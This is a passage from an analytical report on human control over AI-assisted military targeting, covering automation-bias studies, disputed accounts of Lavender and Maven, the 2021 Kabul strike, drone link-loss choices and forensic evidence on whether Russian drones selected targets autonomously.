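The same study probably overstates how often people reject correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did so in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. For the cadets, this was 229 rejections in 516 trials. But 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. If all 229 were real rejections, cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count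 includes many rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of aversion. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when the strike would cause much civilian harm. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the evidence. The researchers found no sign of automation bias.

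This counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the computer proposes, but Shereshevsky acknowledges that the evidence has limits. The experiment compared trust in software with trust in people, and an officer can trust both too much. Participants also knew that researchers were watching, an objection a reader raised in a comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), where the security expert Bruce Schneier had posted the study's abstract.

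The findings are more consistent than they first appear, because people resisted bad advice when they had been trained and could check it, and followed it when they had no information of their own to judge it by. If that is right, a sharper picture, a second source and enough time will help operators more than being told to be sceptical. None of the experiments tested operators at the end of a twelve-hour shift, with alerts piling up and their own unit under fire.

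Better software may even weaken the operator's check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, most of it outside the military, in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

People can also die when operators distrust a system that is correct. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed otherwise.

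### Disputed accounts of target lists in Gaza

Avengers finds objects in video. Other decision-support systems search many kinds of records and propose people or buildings to attack. The best known are the Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza after October 2023. The Gospel proposes buildings, and Lavender reportedly rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group.

The main account of Lavender comes from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, which published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in April 2024. According to these officers, the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war, and the army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of these were wrong. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check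 that the target was male. They also said the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant.

The Israeli army rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. According to the army, an analyst must examine each target independently, and officers must assess the expected advantage and civilian harm of every strike.

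Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the reported claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders had decided to require. If so, the fault would lie in the commanders' standard rather than in the speed of the reviews. If commanders lowered the certainty they required, an analyst could spend an hour on each name, apply the rule faithfully and still approve people who were not fighters.

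On the disputed figures, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in less than five weeks. So if the reviews really took only 20 seconds, a lack of staff does not explain that well. An error rate of 10 percent would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not that many were wrongly killed, since the army did not attack everyone on the list.

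Both sides agree that software helped to sort intelligence about people and that a human formally approved each strike. They disagree about the facts that would show whether this approval was more than a formality. The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long reviews took and how many proposals its officers turned down, even if it withheld names.

### The war against Iran

In its 2026 war against Iran, the United States relied on a comparable system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help, and 13,000 within a month. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) attributes 13,500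 strikes to the United States alone and states that Maven supported almost all of them.

The first day's thousand strikes averaged one every 86 seconds, but planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war, so that rate doesn't show how long people took to approve each strike. The later pace of more than 400 a day for a month is better evidence of how quickly people reviewed targets, because prepared lists run out and people have to check new targets during the fighting. How long they spent on each target is not public.

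The number of reviewers may have fallen too. Before the war, an American corps using Maven with 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Many of the 2,000 were presumably moving data around and are no longer needed for that, but some would also have noticed when a building on the target list had become a clinic.

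Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that armies use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. A crew may have conditions for calling off a single attack, but Hudson objects that no American rule requires a pause in the campaign and an independent audit after a strike that gravely harms civilians.

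Critics have linked AI to particular deaths, with evidence of varying quality. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an outsider's interpretation and does not establish that software proposed the school as a target. The evidence is stronger for Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. After an investigation, the Independent and the monitoring group Airwars described him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting, according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*. That acknowledgement does not show that the software, rather than the people using it,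 made the mistake.

Long target lists would be a problem even if every approval were correct. International humanitarian law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Each strike might pass the proportionality test by itself, but together the strikes could destroy a city.

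He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have proposed presuming a software-assisted strike unlawful if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that armies would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that a defender might respond by hiding among civilians. It is also unclear whether an army bent on destruction would have caused much less of it without the software.

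Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would remove the risk that officers defer to software, but they could still act on their own mistaken beliefs, as happened in the 2021 Kabul strike.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, American forces were looking for a second attacker. Intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. A team watching through remotely piloted Reaper drones spotted one near a building the team associated with Islamic State and followed the car for about eight hours.

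The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The team saw him collect colleagues, stop at an office and load containers into the car. They thought the containers held explosives, but New York Times reporters later concluded that they held water. When Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his home, the team launched a missile. It killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

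People selected the car, analysts watched it on several video feeds, and a commander gave the order. Nothing in the public account suggests that software chose the target. This was a supervised strike as this report uses the term, and the people involved had far more time and far better cameras than an FPV crew has. The military at first defended the strike, and its most senior officer called it "righteous". It admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times published its investigation.

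Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the mission, combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the team had decided that the car was a threat, they mistook an ordinary working day for preparation for an attack.

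Of the six steps, identification failed because it seemed to rest on many observations, but one early suspicion had influenced them all, so they were not independent. The check for civilians also failed. Said found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss for anyone not looking for one. That left enough time to call off the strike, but the people with the authority to do so did not know of any reason to.

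Eight hours of surveillance therefore gave less protection than the length suggests, because everyone watching worked from the same hypothesis. Said recommended better procedures for detecting civilians before a strike, and a "red team" alongside the strike team to argue that the target might be innocent. A unit that receives its targets from Avengers or Maven could also use a red team, provided that its members see the video before they see the label.

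## Keeping control after the target is locked

Around New Year 2026, The New York Times reported on a Ukrainian attack with a Bumblebee quadcopter. The pilot chose a building and handed control to the software, and the drone flew on by itself after the radio signal dropped. The Bumblebee can dive into its target after losing contact with its pilot, even through heavy jamming, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. Developers and soldiers say such drones have made thousands of combat flights against warehouses, equipment and positions that ordinary drones could not reach, according to another summary, Charter 97's *NYT* (2026).

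This was a supervised strike because a person selected the building, but nobody could stop the drone once the signal dropped. The approach was simpler than chasing a truck because a building doesn't move. If someone had walked up to the door in the last seconds, the crew might have seen it through a second drone overhead, but they could not have diverted the Bumblebee.

### How much time the crew has

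A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second. If the software locks onto a target 1 kilometre away, the drone arrives 36 seconds later. From 300 metres, it arrives in 11 seconds.

The crew can't use all of that time. The video arrives late, so the operator sees the scene as it was a moment earlier. The operator then has to notice a change and decide what to do, the command has to reach the drone, and the drone has to turn. Suppose the video is 2.5 seconds late, the operator needs 2 seconds, and the command and the turn take another 1.5. The drone flies 167 metres in those 6 seconds. All of these figures are assumptions, and they apply only if the operator is already looking at the right part of the screen.

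| Distance at lock | Time to impact | Usable time with a 6-second delay | Usable time with a 3-second delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 m | 36 s | 30 s | 33 s |
| 500 m | 18 s | 12 s | 15 s |
| 300 m | 11 s | 5 s | 8 s |

With a 6-second delay, the operator cannot protect anyone who enters the scene in the last 6 seconds before the strike. In that time, a person on foot covers about 8 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 83. The crew therefore has to check a wider area than the explosion will reach.

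The drone's own camera gives the operator a poor view of people and vehicles near the target. With a 40-degree field of view, the picture is only about 121 metres wide when the drone is 167 metres from the target, so a car 83 metres to one side is outside the frame. From 1 kilometre the picture is 728 metres wide, but if it has 1,280 pixels across, a standing adult is about 3 pixels tall. Locking from further away gives the operator more time, but a person on foot would be nearly invisible for much of it. A second drone circling the target can give a better view throughout.

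A drone takes longer to reach a target that is moving away from it. If a truck drives directly away at 60 kilometres an hour, a drone flying at 100 closes the gap at only 40. From 1 kilometre behind, the drone needs 90 seconds to catch up, and by then the truck has gone another 1.5 kilometres. If the operator approved the attack when the truck was on an open road, it may be in a village by the time the drone hits it.

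Jamming shortens the usable time further. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team, called standard FPV drones "highly susceptible" to it, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). If a jammer on the target blocks the link within 300 metres, a drone that locks on at 1 kilometre flies for about 25 seconds with a link and then about 11 seconds without one. If it locks on at 300 metres, the crew has no usable time.

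Even with a working link, the operator may be looking elsewhere. Kakissis watched a test in which The Fourth Law's pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. After a red flash confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the control stick. "Professor is doing nothing", a colleague said, using the pilot's call sign. A pilot who no longer has to steer could use the last 500 metres to search the surroundings for people, but could also start preparing the next drone. The colleague offered the assurance that humans select the target, but that safeguard does not determine what they do after the lock.

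More time to look at the target helps only if the pilot is willing to stop. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (Bellini, 2026) reports on a video that Russian military channels celebrated as the "elimination" of enemy forces. Independent monitors realised that it showed an FPV drone attacking a young civilian. The pilot had 15 seconds to look at the target and struck anyway.

### What the drone does when the link fails

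Designers have to decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact after locking onto a target will continue the attack, break it off or destroy itself.

Terminal guidance is useful against jamming because it lets a drone continue its strike after losing the link to its operator. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells add-on modules that give cheap FPV drones this ability, according to Newser. Ukraine also says that the drones that hit Russian aircraft in 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets after losing their signal, Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported. This approach is much better suited to a military aircraft on an airfield, where few civilians are likely to walk past, than to a van on a public road.

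The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes jamming as impossible once an AI drone has locked on to its target. Even if jamming can no longer save the target, it can still prevent the pilot from calling off the attack.

| Response to a lost link | Cost in missed targets | Risk to bystanders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Only the misses that the guidance makes anyway | Nobody can stop the drone if civilians arrive or the software follows the wrong object |
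| Break off | The target may escape, and the crew may lose the drone too | Low at the target, but an armed drone has to go somewhere |
| Self-destruct | The target may escape, and the crew always loses the drone | Depends on who is below or nearby when the drone explodes |

Breaking off an attack is safer for people near the target, but the drone may not get far. Newser lists short battery life among the new weapons' weaknesses. A drone that cannot return may come down in a field with its explosive intact, where a farmer or child could find it days later. Self-destruction removes most of that danger and also keeps the drone's electronics from the enemy. This matters to armies because Russia studies captured Ukrainian equipment, and CSIS found that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to make it harder to copy. But over a town, an explosion in the air may be worse than a controlled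 landing.

Whether a drone should continue or break off when it loses its link depends heavily on the place. In an invented example, a unit locks onto 100 targets and loses the link in 40 of these attacks. If every drone continued, 75 percent would hit, for a total of 75 hits. If the drones broke off whenever the link failed, only 60 would continue, and the same hit rate would give 45 hits, 30 fewer.

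On a track that civilians have left, someone might walk up to the target in 1 percent of the 40 attacks after the link fails. Breaking off would then prevent 0.4 such cases, or one for every 75 hits given up. On a busy road, if the figure were 20 percent, breaking off would prevent 8 cases, or about one for every 4 hits given up. The crew may be able to try again with another drone, so a lost hit is often only a delay. But if the truck is carrying shells to a gun that is firing on the crew's own infantry, a delay can get soldiers killed.

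This favours letting the commander set the response before each mission instead of having the manufacturer set it once for every drone. The setting also needs to specify how long the signal must be gone before the link counts as lost. A drone that broke off after every half-second gap would rarely finish an attack, while one that waited 2 seconds would fly another 56 metres before turning.

Under U.S. Department of Defense policy, a drone that loses its link may keep flying towards the truck its operator selected, as long as it can finish the attack within the policy's limits on time and area. If it could no longer do so, it would have to break off, because it could not ask the operator for input.

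### Staying connected by cable

A fibre-optic drone avoids much of this problem because its pilot has no radio link to lose. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to cross 20 kilometres of fibre, so nearly all the remaining delay comes from the camera, the screen, the pilot and the time the drone needs to turn. If these total 3 seconds instead of 6, the pilot can call off the attack until the drone is 83 metres from the target, half the earlier distance.

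The Institute for the Study of War reported that in early 2026 Russian forces were using fibre-optic drones, among other types, against railway tracks, supply routes and troop movements near Slovyansk. These drones cannot fly further than the length of fibre they carry, and a longer spool adds weight. The fibre can also catch on trees or buildings and break. If it breaks on a drone that also has a lock function, the designers face the same choice as with a lost radio signal. Cables also don't help an army that is short of pilots, because every drone needs its own pilot throughout the flight.

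The cable also does not stop a pilot from choosing to attack civilians. A pilot with clear video to the end can recognise a civilian and either call off the strike or carry on. If the pilot carries on, a recording of that video would be strong evidence against them.

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones. A fibre-optic drone flown by hand would probably be excluded for the same reason.

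### One operator with several drones

Armies short of pilots want each person to handle more drones. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets one operator manage dozens at once, according to Newser. A true swarm differs in that its drones communicate with each other and adapt together. CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms in early 2025.

An operator may be able to manage dozens of drones while they fly to an area or wait above it, because little changes from minute to minute. But if 24 drones lock on at 500 metres at the same moment, the operator has only 18 seconds to supervise all their final approaches, or 0.75 seconds per drone. Holbrook and colleagues showed each aerial picture for a similar time, 0.65 seconds, in their experiment on overtrust.

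Suppose a proper look at one video feed takes 3 seconds. With a 6-second delay, only the first 12 of the 18 seconds are useful, so the operator can look once at each of four drones. The other 20 fly to their targets without anyone checking them after lock, although the operator is still formally on the loop for all 24. The first four also go unwatched for most of the approach.

An army could keep the labour savings and some of the supervision by limiting how many drones may attack at once. One operator could oversee 24 drones in the air but release them one at a time. At 18 seconds per approach, the whole series would take a little over seven minutes. This would give the enemy time to scatter or take cover after the first explosion, and the drones waiting their turn would use up battery power. Alternatively, several people could each take over a few drones for the approach, though the army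 would then save less labour.

The operator also needs to know which drone most needs attention. An alarm that goes off when a person appears near a target would help, but software would again be filtering what the operator sees. If the alarm misses someone lying in a ditch, an operator watching 24 feeds is unlikely to notice that person.

### Interceptors and the case for less supervision

Having one operator supervise many aircraft makes the most sense when the targets are other drones. Russia launches dozens or hundreds of attack drones at once from several directions, and flying each interceptor by hand limits how many a pilot can stop, as Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* explains. The stated goal in Ukraine is to move operators from piloting to oversight, so that one person can manage several interceptors and each interceptor reliably destroys one Shahed, according to Kyiv Post's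 *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*.

For most interceptors, continuing the attack after a lost link is the better default. A Shahed has no crew to kill, and it is usually flying towards people. If the interceptor breaks off, the Shahed may go on to hit an apartment block and kill civilians, whereas breaking off an attack on a truck usually means losing a military opportunity.

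The time left to intervene also depends heavily on the direction of approach. If an interceptor flying at 250 kilometres an hour chases a Shahed flying at 180, it closes the last 500 metres in about 26 seconds. If they meet head-on, it takes about 4 seconds, which is too short for a person to do much after lock, even with a good link.

The companies and officials who promote these systems supply most of the evidence about them. DroneXL (2026) described a demonstration of the P1-SUN interceptor by its Ukrainian maker, SkyFall. The software detected a lightweight replica of a Shahed long before the pilot could have, marked it with a green square, and flew towards it once the pilot let go of the controls. Engineers had trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. SkyFall said in June that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November, among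 thousands of interceptions in all. That is at most about 5 percent, so pilots were still making nearly all interceptions without this help.

Other interceptors automate more. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defense, describes a system, tested in combat in the Kharkiv region, that automates 95 percent of an interception from launch to destruction. The operator selects a target and gives the command to engage. The software then guides the interceptor toward the target, identifies the enemy drone, and tracks and attacks it.

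In that sequence the software identifies the drone after the person has ordered the attack. If the operator has seen only a moving mark on a map, the software makes the last check that the object is a Shahed. This matters most where other aircraft are flying. Airliners, medical helicopters and friendly aircraft have people aboard, and the argument for light supervision does not apply if the software mistakes one for a drone. Closed airspace, reliable signals from friendly aircraft and limits on the size and speed of permitted targets would reduce this risk.

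People on the ground are also at risk, because a damaged Shahed can fall on them with its warhead, and so can an interceptor that misses. The operator may be unable to prevent this in the last seconds, but commanders can choose where interceptors wait so that more of the wreckage lands in fields. These choices are important because so many drones are intercepted. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* cites the Ukrainian commander Syrskyi as saying that Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026 alone.

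The same aircraft can also move from hunting drones to hunting people. The US Army has assessed an early Bumblebee for reconnaissance and for use against drones. In a State Department release quoted by the defence publisher Janes, an American officer said it could destroy hostile drones in the air or follow them back to their launch point "to identify the operator". If a crew then attacks the operator, that person may be in a house with other people. Permission to supervise lightly should therefore depend on what the interceptor is attacking and where, and should end when it follows a drone back to its launch point.

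### Whether approval before lock is enough

When a drone chooses its own target, like the Russian one described in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), a human may never have approved that target. For other drones, people disagree about whether a careful decision before the target is locked is enough.

People who think selecting the target is enough human control, even if the operator cannot stop the drone after it locks, can point to artillery. A crew cannot recall a shell, and a long shot can take more than half a minute to land, about as long as a drone takes to reach a target it locked onto from 1 kilometre away. The gunners are still considered to have had control over the attack. The US definition similarly treats a "fire and forget" weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its target. US policy does not always require an operator to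 select the target, however. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed Pentagon requirement for a human in the loop a myth.

The opposing view is that a drone differs legally and morally from a shell because it has a camera and can turn away, and an operator with a working link can make it do so. The duty of precaution requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, and more are feasible with a drone. On this view, a crew needs a reason to give up the ability to stop an attack, particularly if it could have kept that ability by using a fibre-optic drone or waiting a short time.

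For example, an operator finds a military truck parked on a farm track, sees nobody nearby and locks on from 1 kilometre. Twelve seconds later, 24 seconds before impact, a woman on a bicycle comes round a barn and heads towards the truck.

If the link works and someone is watching, the crew has about 18 seconds to spare. They still have to look again, even if the strike was approved before lock. They should call it off, because the truck is parked and another drone could hit it in ten minutes. If the woman appears 2 seconds before impact, even a crew with a fibre-optic cable and a 3-second delay can't react in time, so the two views lead to the same result.

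The two views differ if the link failed just after lock. Under the first, the strike may still be lawful if the crew had good grounds to expect that nobody would come. Under the second, the crew should have asked before handing over control whether they could accept 36 seconds without being able to intervene. In that time a person can walk about 50 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 500. The crew's judgement that nobody was nearby would have to hold for that whole area, including the far side of the barn.

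The second view is more convincing for attacks on the ground, but it does not require a live link in every attack. A crew that has watched an empty stretch of front for an hour may have good reason to expect it to stay empty for the next 36 seconds, while a crew that has looked at a farm for only 8 seconds does not. If the truck is moving, the approval also has to cover the road ahead, and the drone should break off before the chase reaches the village.

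## Investigating whether a person chose the target

After the Kabul strike, the American inspector general could question the people who had ordered it and watch the video they had watched. Investigators of a Russian drone strike in Ukraine usually have only wreckage, radio recordings and witnesses. From these they try to work out whether a pilot could have steered the drone at the end of its flight, and whether onboard software selected the target. Some drones have neither a pilot nor software that selects targets. A basic Shahed, for example, only flies to preset coordinates.

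### What investigators can learn from the remains

Specialists at a Ukrainian Defence Ministry institution dismantle the drones and missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes how they document each drone, map its internal systems, trace the parts to their manufacturers and work out what each part does. In October 2026 they were studying a magnetometer, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, from a Geran, the Russian version of the Shahed. They suspected that it kept the drone on course when jamming blocked satellite navigation, but were still investigating a week or two after finding it.

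The ministry gave Laichter access on the condition that the article not name the institution or its staff. This secrecy protects the researchers but makes it harder for outsiders to question them or repeat their work.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radios and antennas | Whether a pilot could have steered by radio | Whether anyone did, or whether the blast tore off a missing antenna |
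| Onboard computer | How demanding the software could be | Which programs ran on it |
| Stored terrain images | Where the drone could navigate by camera | Whether anyone picked a target there |
| Code and trained model | Which objects the software could find, and whether it waited for approval | What it detected on this flight |
| Flight and detection logs | What the software selected, and when | Who planned the mission |
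| Video | What was in view, and sometimes that a live link existed | Whether a person or a program was steering |
| Radio recordings | Whether the drone was transmitting | Signals that the receivers missed |
| Witnesses | Time, direction, number of drones, circling or sudden turns | Who or what caused a turn |

The type of computer on a drone can help investigators tell whether a person chose the target. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, a credit-card-sized board is enough for camera navigation, and similar hardware can home in on an object an operator has picked. Finding and classifying targets takes a more powerful module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin.

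But Molfar and AIN add that no new technology is needed to turn software that prompts an operator to confirm a target into software that attacks by itself. Supervised and unsupervised drones could therefore carry the same Jetson and be distinguishable only by their code and settings.

A drone can receive commands without transmitting, but a pilot who flies by camera needs the drone to send video. If receivers covered the right frequencies and detected no signal, the drone probably had no radio pilot. Investigators still have to look for a cable spool, because a pilot can also control a drone through a fibre-optic cable, without radio signals or an antenna.

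Some evidence is destroyed before anyone can study it. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on military technology, said the AI version of the Molniya carries a separate detonation circuit. Opening the top cover triggers the circuit and destroys the drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). The best-preserved drones are those that failed to explode, so they may differ from the ones that worked.

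### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The operators of the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had programmed it to reach a petrol station. On the way, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

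Nearly everything public about the drone comes from a New York Times investigation, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Ukrainian military commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told the newspaper that no human pilot had guided the drone. They said its software picked the exact target, "most likely propane tanks", once the drone got close to the station.

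They based this on debris from the fatal strike and from other attacks in the city. The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the memory was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images used for navigation and code that showed which objects the software would attack. Air defence officials added that the fatal drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

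Outsiders confirmed much less. Officials showed Times reporters two unexploded drones. The reporters photographed the computers inside and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. The company said it doesn't sell the module in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. Nvidia did not confirm what software was on the computers or whether the drone that killed three people carried a similar one.

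The Russian exile news site Meduza noticed that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) also reports that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July. On 1 July, Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) relayed Beskrestnov's statement that a Molniya had attacked a Ukrainian site without a pilot. These earlier cases make the account of the fatal drone more believable, but they also come from Ukrainian officials, and Lenta.ru repeated Beskrestnov's statement without independently confirming it.

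According to Kramer, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS considers the Nvidia module "the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. For a particular strike, the missing radio link is probably stronger evidence of autonomy, because Nvidia's modules have turned up in several types of Russian weapon and could be doing a different job in each. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found one in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, in August.

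In an invented example, an investigator starts with a 10 percent chance that a particular Molniya selects its own targets. If 90 percent of self-targeting Molniyas and 30 percent of the others carry a Jetson, finding one raises the chance to 25 percent. If 95 percent of self-targeting Molniyas and 5 percent of the others lack an operator link, a missing link alone raises the chance from 10 to 68 percent. Both signs together raise it to 86 percent, provided they are independent within each group.

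The lack of a link is so informative for a Molniya because that drone normally has a pilot, while many Gerans fly to preset coordinates without one. If 60 percent of the Gerans that don't select their own targets also lacked a link, finding no link on a Geran would raise the chance that it selected its own target only from 10 percent to 15 percent.

The place of impact adds little evidence about whether a person chose the target. A propane tank doesn't move, so a drone could reach it by recognising it or by flying to its coordinates. A hit on a moving truck by a drone that never had an operator link would be much better evidence that software on the drone selected the target. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone hit neither the tanks nor the station.

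The software may therefore not have selected a target before the drone hit the wall. The code reportedly shows what the software could attack, but no published log records it detecting a tank on this flight. If it had not selected a target, people died because the drone failed to navigate around a building, and a drone flying to preset coordinates could have hit the same wall. A pilot with live video might have seen the building, or the people below it, and turned away.

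Whether software "chose the target" also depends on what counts as the target. People selected the petrol station, and the software only chose where to hit it, but if the target was a propane tank, the software may have selected it. Under the American definition, the drone might even count as semi-autonomous if its operators had limited it to the tanks at that one station. That classification would be much harder to justify if the drone would attack any propane tank it detected along the route. Investigators might settle this by checking the code for where the software began its search and whether it had to stay within a set area.

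Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", which fits the narrower reading. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, could have been describing the same software when he said that machines were making decisions to strike.

Some retellings omit these details. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, describes the drone as independently selecting and striking the petrol station. According to the investigation the entry draws on, people selected the station and the drone missed it. Someone counting autonomous attacks from the database would credit the drone with more independence and accuracy than the evidence supports.

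The best-supported finding is that no pilot was steering the drone when it crashed. If the officials described the code correctly, the drone probably also carried software that could pick out a propane tank. The claim that this software had already chosen a tank is an inference.

### The V2U

The evidence on the Russian V2U is similar but covers the type of drone more than any one attack. Bondar reports that Ukrainian specialists found that the intercepted drones had no communication parts that would let an operator control them but had computers powerful enough to run recognition software. Observers also saw V2Us fly through jamming, select targets independently and coordinate in groups, apparently by recognising visual markings on one another.

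A drone's behaviour in flight is useful evidence because a drone that turns towards an object nobody could have known about in advance isn't simply following coordinates. But observers can mistake a course correction for a change of target, and would need to know the planned route to tell the difference.

Bondar reasonably concludes from this evidence that the V2U is "likely" fully autonomous. The study relies on public documents, interviews, including with Ukrainian soldiers, and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and the technical analysis of the V2U is Ukrainian. According to its summary, Russia kept deploying the drone "despite resulting civilian casualties". Four months later, Bondar described the Zaporizhzhia strike as the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if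 nobody had documented the deaths well enough.

Russian sources provide little independent evidence. *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reported in September that Beskrestnov had named the V2U and the new Molniya as autonomous drones and said Russia was ahead of Ukraine. RT's experts agreed that Russia had long used such technology. Beskrestnov had a reason to warn of a dangerous gap, and RT had a reason to boast about Russian weapons. Their agreement makes it somewhat more likely that the drones can operate autonomously, but it doesn't show who selected the target in a particular strike.

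### The claim about Chasiv Yar

The report of autonomous killings near Chasiv Yar rests on much weaker evidence. According to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about the test roughly two years later, at a June 2026 press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London.

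*Ukrainian maker says fully autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 test* (2026), a news summary, reports that ten quadcopters flew in a preprogrammed mode with no live video, and that later reconnaissance found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck. If this is accurate, nobody watched the software select these people, and someone attributed the deaths to the drones after looking at the area.

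The reconnaissance would need to rule out other weapons, because Chasiv Yar was heavily contested and a body or burnt truck doesn't show which munition hit it. Before-and-after pictures taken minutes apart, with no other attacks recorded in between, would make Kokhanovskyy's account much stronger. No wreckage, code, log or video has been published that could be used to check it.

Kokhanovskyy may know how the drones worked, but a drone manufacturer also gains publicity from having made a weapon this advanced. The claim fits poorly with Ukraine's official position, which is a small reason to think he was not simply repeating a government message. According to Small Wars Journal, Kyiv is unlikely ever to confirm the claim.

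Later tests make the story more plausible. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had been testing drones in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Ukraine had such software in 2026, but this does not establish that it worked, or killed anyone, in 2024.

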